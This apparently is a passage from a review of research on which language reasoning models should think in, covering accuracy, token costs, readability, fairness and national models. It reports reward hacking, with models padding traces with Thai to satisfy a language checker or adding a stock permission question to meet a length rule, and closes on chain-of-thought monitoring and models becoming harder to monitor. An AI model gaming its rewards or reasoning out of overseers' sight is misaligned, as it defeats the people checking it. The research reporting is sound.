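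For Swahili, extra pretraining seems to matter just as much. In *Show Your Work in Swahili* (November 2026), Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues described Fikiria, a 14-billion-parameter model built on a version of Qwen3 with further pretraining on 20 African languages. They fine-tuned it on about 2,300 translated school problems, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and Swahili working that resembled a reference solution. Its score on 250 school problems rose from 27.2% to 79.2%. The ordinary Qwen3-14B reached 65.6% after the same training.

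OpenAI's much older GPT-4o scored 68.0% with the same prompt, partly because it often put its answers in the wrong format. Two Swahili-speaking members of the research team compared 54 pairs of solutions without knowing which model wrote them. Overall they preferred GPT-4o's, usually for clearer explanations or better reasoning, though they agreed with each other only 41% of the time. When they preferred Fikiria's, it was most often for its Swahili. Fikiria's results show that a fairly small model can do school mathematics in Swahili. But Lundin and colleagues did not train a matching model to reason in English, so the results don't show how much performance Fikiria loses by reasoning in Swahili.

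Rewarding a model for using a language can also produce text that only looks like reasoning in that language. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* when they reproduced M-Thinker, the training method from *Think Natively*. One of M-Thinker's rewards depends on a program that judges, yes or no, whether the response as a whole is in the right language. Another comes from a stronger model that compares the reasoning with English reasoning. On Thai problems, the trained model wrote much of its reasoning in Chinese and English and added enough Thai to satisfy the program. M-Thinker scored 38.2% when the researchers counted only correct answers with at least 80% of their steps in the right language, and 22.9% when they required 95%.

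Their own method first fine-tunes the model on English reasoning with 30% of the steps translated. Reinforcement learning then gradually raises the share of steps that must be in the target language from 10% to 95%, as the model meets each level. The resulting model's score fell only from 37.9% to 34.3% under the stricter count. With Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy on a set of competition problems averaged 38.3% across French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai, compared with 40.0% for a model that was rewarded only for right answers and reasoned mostly in English. This gap is close to the small one Dobler and colleagues found, though none of the five languages is as poorly served as Telugu or Swahili.

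Jinnai's model used a different shortcut, beginning 84.8% of its traces with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem. Jinnai attributes this to the reward's requirement of at least ten tokens of reasoning, which the question was an easy way to meet.

### When English is the wrong choice, or hardly matters

A model that reasons in English risks mistranslating the question. Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2026), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, found that English reasoning was generally more accurate, especially on harder questions, but they also examined its failures. In one Hindi problem about a man who writes to three pen pals, Alibaba's QwQ-32B reasoned in English, took the question to mean two letters a week in total, and got the wrong answer. It got the right answer when it reasoned in Hindi and took the question to mean two letters to each person.

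Using GPT-4o-mini as a judge, Saji and colleagues attributed 77% of QwQ-32B's wrong MGSM answers in low-resource languages to translation errors, and 30% in high-resource ones. The judge agreed with human annotators on 77% of a sample of 150. It checked only whether the English reasoning had dropped or mistranslated something, not whether the model would have succeeded in the original language. Some of the errors may also come from ambiguous questions. In the Hindi pen-pal problem, for example, the word for "each" can apply to the week as easily as to the people.

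A model can also misread a question while reasoning in the question's own language. *DEEPSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, October 2026), a set of tests in 12 Southeast Asian languages, gives an example from Ilocano, a language of the Philippines. The word *lawas* means "week" in the Ilocano problems but "body" in the related language Cebuano, and some models began reasoning about physical health.

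For the strongest models, the choice of language may hardly matter on easy problems. Han and colleagues told models to reason in the language of the question. On MGSM, Google's Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 99.2% in English and averaged 96.4% in eight low-resource languages, including Burmese, Khmer and Lao. On school science, it scored 86.5% and 86.1%. The open model Llama-3.1-8B fell from 87.6% to 38.8% on MGSM. Han and colleagues also compared English and native-language reasoning directly in an older model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, which scored nearly the same on MGSM either way.

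This is good evidence that the best models can answer such questions in many languages. It is weaker evidence about the language they reason in, because a proprietary model may do hidden reasoning in English even when told to use another language.

Some models can't follow an instruction to reason in the user's language. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, August 2026) tested eight models as agents, which break a task into steps and call tools such as a translator. It compared the steps the models took when given the same tasks in up to 41 languages. The models often translated the task into English first, and about 99% of their reasoning text was in plain Latin characters even when the task was in the script used for Hindi. When told to stop going through English, they complied less than 1% of the time.

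The extra translation step also changed what the agents did. With random sampling turned off, the sequences of steps in two runs of Gemma-3-27B had an agreement score of 0.91 when the runs were in the same language and 0.68 when they were in different languages. Translation also uses extra tokens and can introduce errors that a developer who tests only in English would never see. However, the experiment used simulated tools, and we can't tell from agreement between languages which route gives better answers.

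### Paying by the token

Even when accuracy is equal, reasoning in some languages takes more tokens. A model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, usually has longer tokens for the languages most common in its training data. Han and colleagues compared how many tokens the same content takes in different languages. Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese, which use the Latin alphabet, took about as many as English. Lao took nearly 7 times as many as English with GPT-5's tokenizer and 2.3 times as many with Gemini-3-Pro's.

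This expense is small for a short reply, but a chain of thought can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Suppose a problem takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning in English, at $10 per million tokens, and the reasoning in Lao has the same content.

| Reasoning | Tokens | Cost | Share that fits in 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10,000 | $0.10 | All |
| Lao, at 2.3 times English | 23,000 | $0.23 | All |
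| Lao, at 7 times English | 70,000 | $0.70 | 43% |

With the less efficient tokenizer, the model reaches the token limit before it is halfway through its reasoning. Most of these experiments gave every language the same limit, so token limits may explain some of the lost accuracy.

Models also tend to answer less accurately in languages that use more tokens. For a model trained on English reasoning, Barua and colleagues found a correlation of −0.82 across languages between average response length in tokens and accuracy on AIME. The correlation weakened to −0.16 when they measured length in bytes, which suggests that much of the pattern comes from how the tokenizer divides each language. Part of it could also be that models write more when they are stuck.

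Reasoning in English avoids most of the extra tokens, since only the question and the final answer need to be in Lao. A better tokenizer also helps, without changing the language of the reasoning. GPT-5's and Gemini-3-Pro's tokenizers differ about threefold in the number of tokens they use for Lao.

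## The dispute over which language models should think in

Reasoning in the user's language usually makes a model less accurate, and often makes it use more tokens. Most people who want it anyway argue that users can only check reasoning they can read. Others argue that models should treat languages fairly, or want models that suit their own country or region. Many researchers would rather let a model reason in whichever language makes it most accurate, and give only the answer in the user's language.

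### Reasoning that users can read

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) argue that Greek models should think in Greek. They work at Sophea AI, an Athens company that releases such models. They write that for a Greek model "the trace is the product", and they count an English reasoning trace as a defect even when the answer is right, because a Greek user may be unable to read, check or correct it.

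Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B never reasoned in Greek when answering 1,000 Greek questions. When told to reason in Greek, it wrote 72% of its reasoning traces in English and the rest in a mixture of languages.

They then fine-tuned four models, from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA, on worked solutions in Greek. A commercial model wrote most of these solutions directly in Greek, because translated English solutions tended to be tidy summaries without the false starts and corrections that they wanted the models to learn. Barua and colleagues, however, had better results with translations in most languages. The training data also paired Greek problems with their English originals, so that the models would learn to use the language of the question. After training, all four models reasoned in Greek on 97% to 98% of Greek questions.

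The fine-tuned Qwen model scored 73.7% on 5,156 Greek questions, down from 80.6%, but the drop is hard to interpret. Changing only the random seed when retraining one configuration moved its score by up to 7.7 points. About a quarter of the fine-tuned model's answers also lacked the final line that the marking program looked for. A better comparison kept the questions and the answer language the same and changed only the language of the reasoning trace. The difference was 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. Reasoning in Greek may therefore reduce accuracy little after training, though tests this noisy could miss a loss of a few points.

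Readable reasoning matters more when nobody can look up the right answer. In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied moral dilemmas in six languages. In one English example, a fire chief took wood for himself from trees that off-duty firefighters had cut down. Qwen3-4B had to judge his punishment from the viewpoint of someone who values both strict public ethics and forgiveness for honest mistakes. The intended answer was "ambiguous", but the model approved of the punishment. Its reasoning dealt with duty and institutions but gave forgiveness too little weight, and a reader of the trace could notice this and object.

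Lee and colleagues found that making Qwen3-4B reason in the user's language, without other changes, lowered its average score by 2.17 points. The score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to the answers "yes", "no" and "ambiguous". They then had the model choose relevant moral principles before reasoning, and trained it on its own reasoning traces that had led to correct answers. With these changes, the model scored 2.02 points higher when reasoning in the user's language than the original model did when free to choose its language.

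They conclude that training removes the trade-off between legibility and accuracy, but the experiment doesn't quite establish this. The trained model also had the moral principles and practice with similar dilemmas, and it wasn't compared with a model trained in the same way to reason in English, which might have gained more. In Hindi, the original model still did best when left to choose its own language.

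### Translating the trace instead

A user who can't read English could read a translation of an English reasoning trace, or a summary like the ones OpenAI showed o1's users. The model would keep the accuracy of reasoning in English, and its developer would need to translate only when someone asked.

An experiment by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, shows why letting a model reason in a language other than the user's is attractive. They gave the 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 questions in one language along with reasoning traces it had written in another. The model solved fewer than 30% of the Telugu problems in MGSM when given its own Telugu traces, but 87% when given the traces it had written in Chinese. Making this model reason in Telugu lets the user read its reasoning, but also makes that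 reasoning much worse.

Translation also seems to preserve the information in a trace that the model uses. When Zhao and colleagues put Swahili and Telugu traces through Google Translate, the model usually did better with the English versions than with the originals. But users would need traces translated from English into their own language, and translating into a low-resource language is generally harder than translating out of it. A user who finds a strange step also can't tell whether the model or the translator made the mistake. A summary is even riskier because it can leave out the step that went wrong.

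### Whether the answer depends on the trace

Even a trace in the user's own language can mislead. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Zhao and colleagues tested one aspect of faithfulness by changing a number in the last sentence of a trace and checking whether the model gave the changed number as its answer. The table shows the percentage of answers in which it did, for four distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 on MGSM.

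| Parameters | English | German | Chinese | Swahili | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 56 | 57 | 71 | 53 | 59 |
| 14 billion | 26 | 50 | 54 | 59 | 62 |
| 32 billion | 12 | 43 | 59 | 60 | 61 |
| 70 billion | 24 | 26 | 7 | 53 | 56 |

The three larger models repeated the wrong number much less often in English than in Swahili or Thai. On this measure, a Thai user who reads a Thai trace sees text that influences the answer more than an English trace would. But repeating a wrong number also means failing to notice a mistake. A model that ignores the number may still be using the trace, by working out the right answer from the earlier steps.

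Cutting off the last third of the trace, by contrast, lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 26 points in English, 30 in German and 14 in Chinese. By this measure, its answers depended on English traces about as much as on the others. Two newer Qwen3 models rarely repeated the wrong number in any language, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the test during training.

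The strongest current models may need written reasoning less, whatever the language. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to base models that are better at predicting text.

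This weakens the argument from legibility. If a model can do work that would take a student 40 minutes without writing anything, its trace for a school problem may reveal little about how it got the answer, whether the trace is in Greek or English. Long tasks are a partial exception. AISI also told models to keep certain content out of their reasoning, and the models still had difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words.

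### Fairness between languages

Most fairness arguments concern how well AI serves people who speak languages other than English, and don't settle which language it should reason in. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) notes that English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, while languages with hundreds of millions of speakers in poorer countries have far fewer. It calls for more text in those languages and support for local AI development.

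The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* is a joint commitment whose signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, the African research network Masakhane and India's AI4Bharat. They aim to enable 3.4 billion people whose languages today's models serve poorly to use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years. They plan to share open data, build tests that track progress and turn the data into working tools. Their standard is that AI should work well enough for people to accomplish what matters to them. A model that took a question in Hausa, reasoned in English and replied in good Hausa could meet that standard.

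Open data can likewise improve a model's command of a language without changing the language it reasons in. For example, about half of Sophea AI's Greek training data contained no reasoning, and a third of that half came from Aya, an open multilingual collection of instructions and answers from the research group Cohere For AI.

Lee and colleagues come closer to a fairness argument about reasoning itself. They write that methods designed for mathematics treat reasoning in other languages as a translation of English reasoning, but that moral reasoning differs between cultures. They measured which principles helped their model most in each language. Reasoning from first principles was among the most helpful in English, and authority based on relationships was the most helpful in Spanish. Contractarianism, the view that moral duties rest on agreement, helped in both Korean and Chinese. Lee and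 colleagues connect these differences to cultural traditions, such as Confucianism in Korea and China.

This cultural explanation is doubtful. With 37 principles and six languages, some combinations would stand out by chance. In the same paper, training on Chinese dilemmas raised Korean scores by only 0.8 points, while training on Hindi dilemmas raised them by 2.1, which also counts against the explanation. Even if the explanation is right, a model might apply Korean principles while reasoning in English. Jinnai's model reasoned in Japanese but did no better on questions about Japanese life.

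### National and regional models

The French company Mistral has made reasoning in the user's language a selling point. *Magistral* (2025) calls it "a core design principle" of the company's first reasoning models. In early training runs, the models often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. The text still made sense, but Mistral considered the mixing undesirable for users.

To fix this, Mistral translated a tenth of its English training problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian. A program then checked whether the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. If they were, the model earned an extra reward of 0.1, compared with 0.9 for a correct answer. In the standing instructions before every problem, Mistral also told the model to use the user's language.

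The larger model, Magistral Medium, solved 73.6% of the 2024 AIME competition problems in English. It reasoned in the language of the question on the translated versions, and scored as follows:

| Spanish | French | German | Italian | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69.3 | 68.5 | 66.8 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 63.7 |

Mistral puts the loss at one to three questions on the actual exam. It suggests that the restriction on the reasoning language may be responsible, but adds that the base model had a similar gap between languages. To separate the two explanations, Mistral would have to let the same model reason in English about the French questions, but it reports no such test. It also says the model could reason in languages beyond those in its training problems, but the scores cover only six languages, all with plenty of training text.

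A language reward may not always be necessary. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained their Greek Qwen model further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct, complete and properly formatted answers, regardless of language. It still reasoned in Greek on 98.2% of Greek questions. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed languages when trained without a language reward, but the Greek model had already learned to follow the question's language, and its run was short, with only 2,000 problems.

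Other national projects focus on knowledge of the language. In Kazakhstan, the Qazaq Tili association has worked with OpenAI on tests written in Kazakh, covering areas including grammar, proverbs, translation and children's literature. Kemelova (2026), in *ChatGPT’s Kazakh Language Push Shows Why AI Must Go Beyond English*, reports that the project has also collected 14 billion tokens of Kazakh text. Its stated aim is to improve ChatGPT's Kazakh and reduce cultural mistakes. The text could still affect reasoning, since extra pretraining allowed smaller models to reason in Japanese and improved their reasoning in Swahili.

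The argument against all these efforts is that someone who asks a question in Swahili mostly wants a correct answer in Swahili. If a model gets more answers right by reasoning in English, making it reason in Swahili gives worse answers to the people the policy is meant to help. Whichever language the model reasons in, they can write their questions and read the answers entirely in Swahili.

The case for reasoning in English depends on the language and the training. It's very strong for Telugu in the distilled models and weak for Greek after fine-tuning. Reasoning in English also introduces errors, such as the mistranslated questions that Saji and colleagues found. And if developers treat it as good enough, they have less reason to pay for the training that would close the gap between languages. For moral questions, people may not agree on how to score the answers, which makes it harder to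 identify the highest-scoring language.

### Oversight and safety

Developers, as well as users, may need to read a model's trace. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers can search models' reasoning for signs of an intention to misbehave, because the models think in human language. They acknowledge that this monitoring will miss some misbehaviour and that the ability to do it may be fragile, and they ask developers to consider how development decisions affect that ability.

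By this argument, a model should reason in a language that its overseers can read, which may not be the user's. That language would be English if the company's staff and monitoring programs work best in English. A company whose model reasons in 100 languages needs monitoring that works in all of them.

One possible compromise is to let the model reason in the user's language and switch to English when a reviewer needs to check the reasoning. Results from the Greek models show that this can fail. The table gives the percentage of traces in the requested language when that language differed from the question's.

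| Fine-tuned model | Greek question, told to reason in English | English question, told to reason in Greek |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B | 62.5 | 93.3 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.6 | 44.8 | 83.7 |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5 | 0.0 | 92.7 |
| NVIDIA's NemotronH | 0.0 | 87.5 |

All four models learned from the same Greek data by the same method, and by default they followed the question's language almost equally well. Kirouane and Petrocheilos can't explain why two of them never switched to English. After a separate round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the Qwen model for obeying such instructions, its compliance rose from 44.8% to 53.9%. They advise developers to test each model for this before relying on it.

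Safety training done mainly in English also may not fully carry over to low-resource languages, so developers need to test safeguards in the languages people use, whichever language the model reasons in. The Kazakh tests, for example, include safety.
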